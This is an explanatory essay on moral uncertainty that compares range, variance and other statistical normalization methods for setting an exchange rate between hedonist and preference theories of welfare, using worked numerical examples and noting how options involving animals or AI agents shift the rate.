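# Range and variance normalization of hedonism and preference theories of welfare, and how the result depends on the options counted

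## Two theories of welfare with no common unit

Welfare, or well-being, is whatever is good for a being in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does: hedonist, desire and objective list theories. According to hedonism, a being's welfare consists only in its pleasure minus its pain. According to desire theory, also called preference theory, welfare consists in the satisfaction of the being's preferences, whether or not the being feels anything. Objective list theories add goods, such as friendship, that count for a person whatever she feels about them.

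To decide how to act, someone who finds both hedonism and preference theory plausible needs to know how much pleasure is worth as much as a given amount of satisfied preference. Neither theory provides this exchange rate. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed calculating it by statistical normalization, a family of methods that rescale the two theories until their values have the same spread over some set of options. The rate depends on which options are in the set, and including options that affect animals or AI agents can produce a different rate than human options alone would.

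### Pleasure without preferences, preferences without pleasure

A historian with a painful illness wants to finish her last book. Desk work makes the pain worse, and the months of pain will outweigh the pleasure of finishing. According to hedonism, she is better off if she stops, but according to preference theory, she is better off carrying on if her wish to finish is stronger than her wish to be out of pain.

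Both theories can take all the facts of the case into account. A hedonist counts the historian's pleasure at finishing the book, but only as a feeling, and a preference theorist counts her pain, but only so far as she prefers to be without it. If she died in her sleep the night before the book came out, the usual form of preference theory would still count her preference that it appear as satisfied the next morning, because it requires only that what she preferred happens. A hedonist would not count the publication, because she would not be alive to feel anything about it.

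In people the two quantities mostly rise and fall together, because people tend to want what pleases them and to enjoy getting what they want, but neither definition requires this. A being could feel warmth and pain from moment to moment and have hardly any preferences beyond wanting a present pain to stop. Some simple animals may be like that, and they would matter a good deal on hedonism but rather little on preference theory. A being could also rank outcomes and work towards the ones it ranks highest while feeling nothing. Some AI agents, programs that take many steps in pursuit of a goal, may be like that, if their goals amount to preferences at all, and they would matter only on preference theory. A mistaken rate causes limited error for the historian, since she has something at stake on either theory. For these other beings, the rate largely determines how much they count relative to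 people.

### Choosing when the theory is in doubt

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, rather than about the facts. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between zero and one. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons for an option, and they defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum, across theories, of its choiceworthiness on each theory multiplied by the person's credence in that theory.

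The rule is easier to apply to welfare when the theories compared differ in nothing else. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) uses two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in what has value. On the first, only pleasure and pain have value, and on the second, only satisfied and frustrated preferences do. On each theory, an option's choiceworthiness is the welfare it produces, measured by that theory's standard.

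Suppose a trustee of a charitable fund can choose among four plans for the historian's care. In the table, H is the change in her welfare according to hedonism, and P is the change according to preference theory, both relative to her present state. The numbers are invented.

| Option | What happens to the historian | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong painkillers give her great relief, but they make her drowsy and the book advances slowly | 6 | 1 |
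| B | A lighter dose gives her some relief, and she finishes the book | 2 | 3 |
| C | A sedative with side effects leaves her in slightly more pain, and she abandons the book | −2 | −3 |
| D | She loses her present medication, suffers badly and works a little more slowly | −6 | −1 |

If one hedonic unit were worth one preference unit, and the trustee had a credence of one half in each theory, option A would score 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and option B would score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so she should choose A. If her credence in hedonism were only a quarter, A would score 2.25 and B 2.75, so she should choose B. The options tie when her credence in hedonism is one third. Hedonism can therefore determine her choice even when she thinks it the less likely theory, because the gap between A and B is four units on hedonism and two on preference theory.

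A simpler rule would be to act on whichever theory one finds more likely. This rule gives the trustee no guidance if she finds both equally likely, and at 51 to 49 it requires her to ignore the less likely theory, however much is at stake on it. MacAskill and colleagues reject it partly for this reason. They defend their own rule by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. They imagine a woman, Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about the facts of a chicken's experience or the moral question of what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide what to eat. I think most readers will find this a good argument, but MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their rule applies in this form only where the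 theories share a unit.

### Why the unit is arbitrary

The calculation for A and B treated one hedonic unit as equal to one preference unit, but neither theory justifies this. A theory ranks options, and it may also rank gambles over them. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational preference, numbers can represent it on an interval scale, where differences are comparable with one another but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the function CW represents a theory, so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c.

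On preference theory, for instance, A is exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of C, because ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × (−3) = 1. If we multiply every P in the table by three, A becomes 3, B becomes 9 and C becomes −9, and the gamble is worth ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × (−9) = 3, still equal to A. Every ranking of options and gambles stays the same, so a preference theorist could use either set of numbers without changing any of her judgments.

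The trustee's verdict changes. At equal credence, A now scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and B scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she should choose B, even though her credences, the two theories and the historian's prospects are the same as before.

Moving the zero, by contrast, does not change the ranking of the options. Adding 100 to every P raises each option's expected choiceworthiness by the same 50. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore point out, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, that the rule requires comparing differences between options across theories, not their absolute levels. Tarsney makes the same distinction between matching units and matching levels. One could plausibly say that an empty universe has a value of zero on both hedonistic and preference utilitarianism, but that would align the two scales only at one point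 and would not settle the relative size of their units.

Economists met this problem earlier, when comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A utility function represents one person's preferences, and its unit is arbitrary too. Alice's choices may show how strong her preference for coffee over tea is relative to her other preferences, but not whether it is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

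### The exchange rate

Let r be the number of hedonic units that count as much as one preference unit when the two theories have equal credence. An option's expected choiceworthiness, in hedonic units, is then ½H + ½rP. Doubling every score leaves the order alone, so the trustee can rank her options by

H + rP.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, uses "exchange rate" for any principle that determines when a quantity of one kind of value equals a quantity of another. If one hedonic unit equaled three preference units, r would be one third.

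Option A scores 6 + r and option B scores 2 + 3r. The scores are equal at r = 2, so the trustee should choose A when r is below 2 and B when it is above 2. Options A, B, C and D score 7, 5, −5 and −7 at r = 1, and 9, 11, −11 and −9 at r = 3. The rate can change the order of two options only if the theories rank them differently, so A and B, which both theories rank above C and D, score higher than C and D at every positive rate.

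With unequal credences, the score becomes pH + (1 − p)rP, where p is the credence in hedonism. A trustee with p = ⅓ and r = 1 ranks all options the same way as a trustee with equal credences and r = 2. A badly chosen unit therefore affects the ranking in the same way as extra credence in one of the theories, even though no one has given a reason to believe that theory more.

Some philosophers conclude that no exchange rate between the two theories exists. Tarsney quotes a case from James Hudson, an early critic of hedging between moral theories. An agent has a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realization is. One act yields ten units of pleasure and two of self-realization, and the other yields nine and thirty. Given an exchange rate, the second act has the higher expected value unless a unit of self-realization is worth less than about a nineteenth of a unit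 of pleasure. Hudson argues that the agent cannot have such a rate because she is certain that one of the two goods is worthless. That certainty doesn't rule out a comparison by itself, since a person who knows that only one of two lottery tickets will pay can still compare the prizes. But both prizes are in money, and the two theories of value have no common currency, so Hudson's problem remains even though his argument doesn't establish it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, likewise attributes the failure of a family of rules for moral uncertainty to the assumption that comparisons of value between theories are meaningful.

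Against this, MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who gives equal credence to hedonism and a self-realization theory. She can choose a life of pleasure, a secluded life of study, or a middle path with very nearly the full amount of both goods. They think she should clearly choose the middle path, and they infer that people have intuitions about how even these two goods compare. They may be right, but this intuition hardly narrows the rate, and the trustee needs a far more precise rate to choose between A and B. If the full amount of either good is 100 and "very nearly" the full amount is 99, the middle path comes first at every rate between 1/99 and 99.

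Tarsney looks to the agent's other beliefs for a more precise exchange rate. Suppose the trustee also has some credence in a pluralist theory, on which pleasure and satisfied preferences both matter and one preference unit is worth 1.5 hedonic units. If this theory agrees with hedonism about why and how much pleasure matters, and with preference theory about why and how much satisfied preferences matter, she can use its exchange rate. Then r = 1.5 and she should choose A.

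The method becomes harder to apply when she has credence in several pluralist theories. Suppose her credence is split evenly between a rate of 1 and a rate of 4. If the value of a hedonic unit is held fixed, a preference unit is worth 2.5 hedonic units on average, and she should choose B. If the value of a preference unit is held fixed, a hedonic unit is worth either 1 or ¼ of a preference unit, which averages 0.625, so r = 1.6 and she should choose A. A trustee with no credence in any pluralist theory can't get a rate this way. Statistical normalization doesn't require such credence, only the numbers that each theory assigns to a set of options.

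## How equal range and equal variance fix a rate

To calculate a rate by statistical normalization, the trustee takes the H and P values of her four options and chooses a statistic that measures how spread out a list of numbers is. Call this statistic s. She divides every H by s(H) and every P by s(P), so that both lists have a spread of one, and if she has equal credence in the two theories she adds the results. An option's score is then

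H/s(H) + P/s(P).

Multiplying every score by s(H) leaves the order of the options alone and turns the score into H + (s(H)/s(P)) × P. This is H + rP again, with

r = s(H)/s(P).

The statistic must scale in proportion to the numbers and stay the same when a constant is added to all of them. These conditions keep the arbitrary unit from affecting the result. Tripling every P triples s(P) and cuts r to a third of its value, so rP stays the same for every option and the trustee's choice does not change. Defenders of these methods want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, but they disagree about which statistic achieves this.

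### Range

The range is the value of the best option minus the value of the worst. The H values run from −6 to 6 and the P values from −3 to 3, so

r = range(H)/range(P) = 12/6 = 2.

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equal ranges for moral theories under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It holds that the highest degree of rightness available in a situation should be equal on all competing theories, and so should the lowest. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on the same scale, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. In their example, an agent has equal credence in two theories. One gives three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100. If she adds these values, the last option beats the middle one by 100 to 99. If she first divides the second theory's values by 10,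 both theories have the same range. The middle option then wins with 18, against 10 for each of the others, because it is close to the best option on both theories.

Economists already had the same device for comparing people's preferences, the zero-one rule. It replaces each utility u with

u* = (u − min)/(max − min),

so that everyone's worst alternative has utility 0 and everyone's best has utility 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rank social alternatives by the sum of utilities on this scale. They show that no other ranking satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining individual preferences.

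Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare degrees of preference satisfaction between people, provided that each person's scale has a top and a bottom. He reasons that people at the bottom of their rankings all have no preference satisfaction, so none of them can be lower than another. The ranking covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options before her. He also finds these comparisons implausible and takes this as a reason to reject preference theory. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. Even if they succeeded, they would not fix the trustee's rate. The bottom of a hedonic scale is the worst pain, not an absence of pleasure, and Hausman's argument gives no reason to think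 that the distance from the worst pain to the greatest pleasure equals the distance from no satisfaction to full satisfaction.

### Variance

The variance is the average squared difference from the mean. Both lists in the example have a mean of zero. The squares of the H values are 36, 4, 4 and 36, which average 20, and the squares of the P values are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which average 5. Since the variance is in squared units, the rate uses its square root, the standard deviation (sd):

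r = sd(H)/sd(P) = √20/√5 = 2.

A trustee who uses this rate is in effect comparing z-scores, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out. An option's z-score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Statisticians often use z-scores to compare quantities with no common unit, such as a child's height and her reading speed. The table gives both versions of the trustee's numbers.

| Option | H | P | H, zero-one | P, zero-one | H, z-score | P, z-score |
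|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| C | −2 | −3 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| D | −6 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.34 | −0.45 |

A and B have the same total on either scale, as they must at r = 2. The two methods agree because the two lists have the same shape. In descending order, the H values are 6, 2, −2 and −6, and the P values are half as large, at 3, 1, −1 and −3. Any statistic that meets the two conditions will therefore give a rate of 2. The methods can give different rates only when the lists have different shapes.

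### Other statistics

The range depends only on the best and worst options, and critics have asked why those two should matter so much. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, calls Lockhart's principle arbitrary and asks why one should not equalize the gap between the best option and the mean instead. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to the zero-one rule. He wrote that one could just as well set the utility of the worst alternative at 0 and the sum of the utilities of all the alternatives at 1. That sum equals the gap between the mean and the worst multiplied by the number of alternatives, so Sen's version equalizes this gap if everyone faces the same number of alternatives.

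Neither of them recommended his alternative, but Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors did propose new methods: variance, the mean absolute difference and the mean absolute deviation from the median. The table below gives the rate on each method, first for the original numbers and then for a case in which losing her medication would leave the historian in agony, so that D is worth −18 on hedonism instead of −6.

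| Method | Statistic s | r | r if D is −18 on hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | best minus worst | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | standard deviation | 2 | 4.07 |
| Max-mean | best minus mean | 2 | 3 |
| Mean-min | mean minus worst | 2 | 5 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two options, over all pairs | 2 | 3.8 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average distance from the middle value | 2 | 3.5 |

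Every rate in the last column is above 2, so the trustee should now choose B, which gives the historian less relief than A. The only change is that D, which she was never going to choose, involves more pain. This widens the spread of H, so each hedonic unit counts for less in the other options. Sepielli makes a closely related objection to Lockhart's principle, that it wrongly makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available. The table shows that changing the statistic does not remove this dependence.

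Some of the statistics have a natural interpretation. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, max-mean measures how much an agent could gain by following the best policy rather than a random one, which is roughly what it means to choose well. The range measures the distance from the best achievable outcome to the worst, but it is less clear why the worst should matter to an agent who doesn't intend to bring it about.

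### A theory on which all options are equal

Suppose the historian has died, and the trustee's four plans differ only in what happens to her manuscript. All four have the same value on hedonism, so s(H) = 0 and the formula gives r = 0. Every plan would get the same score, although preference theory ranks some above others. If instead all the plans have the same P, the formula requires dividing by zero.

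When a theory is indifferent between all the options, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make an exception and leave its numbers as they are. This is harmless, because the other theory then determines the choice at any positive rate. Lockhart also made an exception, counting all the options as maximally right on the indifferent theory.

The exception covers only exact indifference. If the trustee divided every H in the original example by a thousand, r would fall from 2 to 0.002 and A would still tie with B. Hedonism would have as much influence on a choice involving a trace of discomfort as on one involving severe pain, but none once the trace was gone. The trustee cannot tell from the four numbers alone whether the stake is smaller or the unit is larger. If she wants small stakes to count as small, she has to calculate the spread over more options than the ones she is choosing between.

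### Four shapes of theory

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord test the methods on four kinds of theory. On a top-heavy theory, most options are about equally good and a few are terrible. On a bottom-heavy theory, most are about equally bad and a few are excellent. On a bipolar theory, options fall into two groups and differ little within each. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and no violation is much worse than another. On an outlier theory, most options are close in value, but a few are far better and a few far worse.

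They draw the shapes as diagrams, but the next table uses invented numbers, with ten options per theory and values between 0 and 1. Its last six columns give the gap between the best and worst options after normalization, as a multiple of the bipolar theory's gap.

| Shape | Values of the ten options | Range | Variance | Mean absolute difference | Deviation from median | Max-mean | Mean-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
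| Bipolar | five at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier | one at 1, eight at ½, one at 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-heavy | nine at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Bottom-heavy | one at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 | 0.56 | 5 |

Since top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, an even-handed method should give them the same gap. Max-mean gives the top-heavy theory nine times the gap of the bottom-heavy one, and mean-min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject both methods for this reason. Anyone defending either method would probably have to explain why rare disasters should count differently from rare triumphs.

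Range normalization passes that test but gives the bipolar theory the same gap as the outlier theory. Two options picked at random differ by the full gap more often than not on the bipolar theory, whereas they usually have the same value on the outlier theory. The bipolar theory will therefore have much more influence in ordinary choices. The other three methods shrink the bipolar theory's gap relative to the outlier theory's, but by quite different amounts, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors admit that intuition doesn't show which amount is right.

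### The case against range

In their main example, Sophie faces another dilemma. She now has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. If the two views have equal ranges, the difference between lying and not lying on the absolutist view is as large as the whole utilitarian scale.

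Suppose Sophie's family has four members, a life saved is worth one happy life, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Saving the family is then worth 4 units on a utilitarian scale that spans 20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its range. Weighted by her credences, the value against lying is 0.01 and the value in favour is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist view were 0.000001%, which Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors find incredible.

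The example assumes that the ranges cover every option Sophie might ever face, but Lockhart's own principle counts only the options in the present situation. If those are just lying and telling the truth, each theory's range is the difference in value it assigns to the two, and utilitarianism wins by 99 to 1.

If ranges are taken over all possible options, the example counts heavily against range normalization. Variance normalization does better, though perhaps not by enough. When a theory sorts options into two groups, the difference in value between the groups is at least two standard deviations. Sophie should therefore lie to save her family only if 0.99 times the value of four lives exceeds 0.01 times two standard deviations, which requires the utilitarian standard deviation to be below 198 lives. If the best and worst outcomes each had more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the total weight, they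 alone would push the standard deviation above that limit, and Sophie should not lie.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* still gives a reason to prefer range. Suppose the trustee has to decide in advance how to answer two possible letters, one on a matter that affects only the historian's pleasure and the other on a matter that affects only her preferences. Now suppose the letter about her preferences might come in blue or black ink, with equal probability. The trustee has more policies, because she could answer blue and black letters differently, and many of the new policies combine a good answer with a bad one. If she gives every policy the same weight, the standard deviation of P falls by a factor of √2 and r rises by 41%, even though the ink matters on neither theory. The range stays the same because the best and worst policies have the same values as before. Anyone who uses variance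 has to correct for such irrelevant distinctions by weighting the options.

### The shape of hedonism and preference theory

The absolutist view is bipolar because one rule divides all options into two groups. Hedonism and preference theory have no such rule. Pleasures and pains vary in intensity and duration, and most people have many preferences of different strengths, so many options will fall between the extremes on either theory.

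The shape also depends on the options. If most of the trustee's plans make little difference to the historian's comfort but a few would leave her in agony, the H values are top-heavy. If she cared only about finishing her book, and each plan either allowed this or didn't, the P values would be bipolar. An AI agent with a single all-or-nothing goal would be an even clearer case, if its goal amounts to a preference.

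Suppose the trustee calculates her rate from ten plans. On hedonism, one is worth 6, eight are worth 0 and one is worth −6. On preference theory, five are worth 3 and five are worth −3. The ranges are still 12 and 6, so range normalization gives r = 2. The standard deviations are 2.68 and 3, so variance normalization gives r = 0.89. If instead the H values are split evenly between 6 and −6, and the P values are 3, −3 and eight zeros, range normalization still gives 2 but variance normalization gives 4.47. In her choice between A and B, the trustee should choose A at a rate of 0.89 and B at 4.47. Range normalization leaves them tied in both cases because it ignores the eight plans between the extremes.

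Range normalization has a further difficulty when a theory has no best or worst option. On the utilitarian versions of both theories, adding another being with positive welfare always makes the world better. If the options include worlds of every size, both ranges are therefore infinite and their ratio is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of variance normalization that it can handle many such theories, provided that the weight of extreme options falls quickly enough as their value grows. If an option worth n units has weight 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the variance is 2. But if the values double from each option to the next while the weights halve, the variance is also infinite, and neither method gives the trustee a rate.

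## Why theories should have equal spread

On one of the trustee's sets of ten plans, range normalization gave r = 2 and variance normalization gave 0.89. To act on either rate, she needs a reason to prefer the statistic behind it. Lockhart expected critics to call his principle ad hoc. He replied, in a passage MacAskill and colleagues quote, that equal ranges let moral theories compete fairly, as an election does when it counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli is willing to grant the analogy with voting, but he sees no reason in it to prefer the range to other statistics. Sen similarly doubted that symmetry could show the zero-one rule to be fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical.

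### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to answer the charge of arbitrariness. They judge each statistic by a principle of equal say, under which theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. MacAskill and colleagues add that, across a wide variety of decisions, a theory's influence should be proportional to the agent's credence in it and to nothing else.

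Theories should have equal spread because a rule for acting under moral uncertainty should not favour one moral theory in advance. A badly chosen unit makes it do so. At a rate of 1,000, a trustee who found hedonism and preference theory equally likely would follow preference theory in almost every choice where the two conflicted.

So far this doesn't favour any statistic, because "influence" could mean several things. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make it precise in two ways.

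### Distance from indifference

A uniform theory, one that is indifferent between all the options, has no influence on any choice. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory.

To define distance, they treat a theory's values as coordinates. With two options, each theory is a point on a plane, with the value of one option as the horizontal coordinate and the value of the other as the vertical coordinate. The uniform theories, such as (0, 0) and (17, 17), lie on a diagonal line. Adding a constant to both values moves a point parallel to this line, so its distance from the line doesn't change. The table uses their three example theories.

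| Values of the two options | Nearest uniform theory | Distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 1 | −1.5 and −1.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Giving the theories equal say then means rescaling them until all three distances are the same. If the common distance is 1, the gap between the two options becomes 1.41 on every theory. The theory with values −4 and 1 favours the second option by 5 units, and the theory with values 3 and 4 favours it by 1 unit. After rescaling, both favour it equally.

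The same method works for any number of options. With n options, the nearest uniform theory gives each of them the mean value m, and the distance is

√((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) = √n × sd.

The paper describes this distance as equal to the standard deviation, but its formula gives √n times the standard deviation, as the table shows for n = 2. This does not affect r, because the trustee calculates both theories' distances over the same options, so √n cancels when she divides one by the other. For her four original plans, the distances are √80 and √20, and r is 2 as before.

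All this assumes straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Two other common measures are the sum metric, which adds up how far each option's value has to move to reach the uniform theory, and the maximum metric, which counts only the largest of these moves. The next table applies all three to the case where losing her medication would leave the historian in agony, so the H values are 6, 2, −2 and −18.

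| Metric | Value of every option on the uniform theory nearest to H | Distance for H | Distance for P | r | Statistic it equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −3, the mean | 18.22 | 4.47 | 4.07 | standard deviation |
| Maximum | −6, halfway between best and worst | 12 | 3 | 4 | range |
| Sum | anything from −2 to 2, the middle of the list | 28 | 8 | 3.5 | mean absolute deviation from the median |

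The maximum distance is half the range, and the sum distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median. Each metric therefore supports a different normalization method. With two options, all three distances are fixed multiples of the gap between the options' values, so the two-dimensional diagram gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

The argument does exclude max-mean and mean-min. On all three metrics, a theory and its mirror image are equally far from uniform, but these two statistics usually give them different spreads.

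Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour the Euclidean metric partly because it treats all directions in the space alike, so that rotating a point about the diagonal doesn't change its distance from the diagonal. Consider a theory that gives four options the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, and another that gives them 1.41, 1.41, −1.41 and −1.41. The two are equally far from uniform on the Euclidean metric, but the first is further on the maximum metric and the second is further on the sum metric. The choice of statistic has to settle whether a few large differences give a theory as much influence as many moderate ones. Symmetry under rotation seems a weak reason for any answer, because the axes of the space are options and a rotated axis generally corresponds to no option. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that the choice may come down to mathematical taste, and they don't rest their case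 for variance on this argument alone.

### The chance of being decisive

Their other argument is based on voting power. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Moral theories have credences instead of single votes, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors consider an agent who doesn't yet know how her credence will be divided. They ask how likely it is that a tiny increase in her credence in one theory would change which option she should choose.

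Suppose the trustee is choosing between A and B and, given the rest of her credence, A's lead over B is equally likely to be any amount between −10 and 10. She now moves 1% of her credence to hedonism, on which A is better by 4. This raises A's lead by about 0.04, so it changes the verdict only if A was behind by less than that. The chance of this is about 0.04/20, or 0.002. If she had instead moved the 1% to preference theory, on which B is better by 2, the chance would have been about 0.001.

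The chance of being decisive is thus proportional to the difference in value between the two options. With more options, a small shift in credence will almost never affect more than two of them at once, so we can add up the chances over all pairs to get a total proportional to the mean absolute difference in value between options. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the theories should have equal mean absolute differences.

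But decisions also vary in importance. On utilitarianism, whether someone is pricked with a pin matters far less than whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore think it more natural to multiply the chance of changing the verdict by the improvement that would result. For A and B, this expected gain is 0.002 × 4 = 0.008 on hedonism and 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 on preference theory. Doubling a difference doubles both the chance and the improvement, so the expected gain is proportional to the square of the difference. The average squared difference between two options picked independently at random is twice the variance. If equal say means equal expected gain, the theories should have equal variances.

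Although expected gain is a number of units, this argument doesn't presuppose the unit it is meant to supply. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors require the agent to measure gains on the same scale that she uses for choosing, which is enough to fix the scale. Multiplying all of a theory's values by k multiplies its expected gain by k², so for any theory that isn't uniform, only one scale brings the gain to a given level.

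They conclude that variance is the best statistic because it is the only one that both arguments support. These arguments weaken the charge of arbitrariness but don't eliminate it. Four statistics can still be defended, each under some definition of influence. For the ten plans, range gives 2, variance gives 0.89, the mean absolute difference gives 0.72, and the mean absolute deviation from the median gives 0.4. The trustee could justify using any of these numbers on principle, even though the largest is five times the smallest.

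### Assumptions about which options occur together

The proof about voting power involves two probability distributions. One covers the sets of options that the agent might face, and the other covers the values that the rest of her credence might give those options. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors assume the following, and describe the last three as assumptions of ignorance, by analogy with treating all patterns of votes as equally likely:

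- **Smoothness.** The distribution of values has no jumps, so exact ties have no probability.
- **Boundedness.** The influence of a small amount of credence has a finite average over all the decisions the agent might face.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping the labels of two options doesn't change any probabilities.
- **Full coverage.** The distribution of values leaves no region of possible values empty.
- **Independence.** The probability that an option appears in a decision doesn't depend on which other options appear there.

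Independence looks doubtful when options fall into kinds, because options of one kind tend to appear together. A hospital board chooses between plans for patients, a farm inspector between plans for animals, and a software company between ways of running its AI agents. A choice between a hospital plan and a farm plan is rarer.

This can change the rate a lot. Suppose half of the trustee's decisions are about the historian, with the original plans A to D, and half are about a herd of cattle. The four plans for the cattle are worth 26, 22, 18 and 14 on hedonism and 1, 3, −3 and −1 on preference theory. Over all eight plans, the standard deviation is 10.95 on hedonism and 2.24 on preference theory, so r = 4.9 and she should choose B for the historian. But the differences within each decision have not changed, and equalizing the expected gain over the decisions she faces gives r = 2, at which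 A and B tie. The higher rate comes entirely from the 20 units on hedonism that separate the average cattle plan from the average plan for the historian, and she never has to choose between those. Without independence, each pair of options has to be weighted by how often the two appear in the same decision, and the result is no longer the ordinary variance.

The proof's symmetry assumption, that near ties are equally common for every pair of options, is doubtful for a related reason. A theory that gives little weight to animals gives little weight to all of them, so two options that affect only animals will often be close in value when the agent's theories other than hedonism are weighed together. Near ties are then more common between two animal options than between an animal option and a human one, so a small credence in hedonism more often decides the choice between two animal options.

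Smoothness can fail when the options affect only AI agents. If AI agents feel nothing, hedonism gives all these options exactly the same value. If the rest of the decision-maker's credence is in hedonism or other theories that tie the options, any credence in preference theory, however small, determines which options are best. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors discuss the general form of this case in their appendix. The probability of changing the set of best options jumps from zero to one as soon as credence in preference theory rises above zero, so the rate of change that their proof equalizes doesn't exist.

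The other assumptions look less troublesome. Full coverage serves mainly to ensure that near ties are possible. Boundedness could fail if the number of animals or AI agents at stake in a decision grew faster than such decisions became rare, but variance normalization has trouble with those cases anyway.

The proof also assumes, in a step the list omits, that the number of options in a decision is independent of which options are in it. This doesn't follow from the independence assumption, since a decision that contains both A and B has at least two options. The gap is easy to repair if all options are equally likely to appear, because every pair then has the same distribution of set sizes. It matters little if there are many options and each is rare. It would matter more if decisions about AI agents typically offered hundreds of options and decisions about patients only three or four.

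### What equal spread is for

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish three reasons someone might give two theories equal spread. She might believe that the theories really compare this way. She might believe that they compare differently, but rescale them so that a theory with enormous stakes doesn't dominate her decisions. Or she might believe that no true comparison exists, but need a common scale because she has to act.

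The same aims arise when economists compare people. One could hold that everyone's best prospects really are equally good for them, and everyone's worst equally bad. Or one could accept that a person with enormously strong preferences has more at stake than others, but reduce her influence so that she doesn't get her way every time. Voters can use range voting without accepting either view, because it lets them reach an agreement without deciding whose preferences are stronger.

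Fairness is a good reason to give people equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors consider the objection that it can't be a reason to give theories equal influence, because a theory such as hedonism has no interests and isn't wronged when preference theory outweighs it. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a choice, the agent should presumably represent the stakes under that theory as small.

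The objection succeeds if equal spread is meant to report how theories really compare. Giving two theories equal influence may be desirable, but that is no evidence that they have equal stakes. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably accept comparisons that equal spread rules out.

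In one of their cases, a utilitarian who counts only humans comes to count all sentient animals as well. She considers an empty world, a world of 100 humans, and a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, where each animal's life is worth half a human's. Her old view gives the three worlds the values 0, 100 and 100. Her new view would naturally give them 0, 100 and 500, with each human worth the same as before. Giving both views the same range changes the new values to 0, 20 and 100, as if counting animals had made her value humans only a fifth as much.

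In another case, Meursault reads nihilist literature and gradually gives up his values. He stops believing in the value of art, then in any reason to help others, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally say that less and less seems to matter. If every theory has the same spread, however, the total amount at stake stays constant and his own happiness becomes more important each time he gives up something else, until the last step, when nothing matters at all.

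Hedonism and preference theory face the same difficulty. If the trustee takes her rate of 1.5 from a pluralist theory, as in Tarsney's method, giving the two theories equal spread over her four plans still produces a rate of 2. She would then have to call her own view a mistake because of a calculation that doesn't take it into account.

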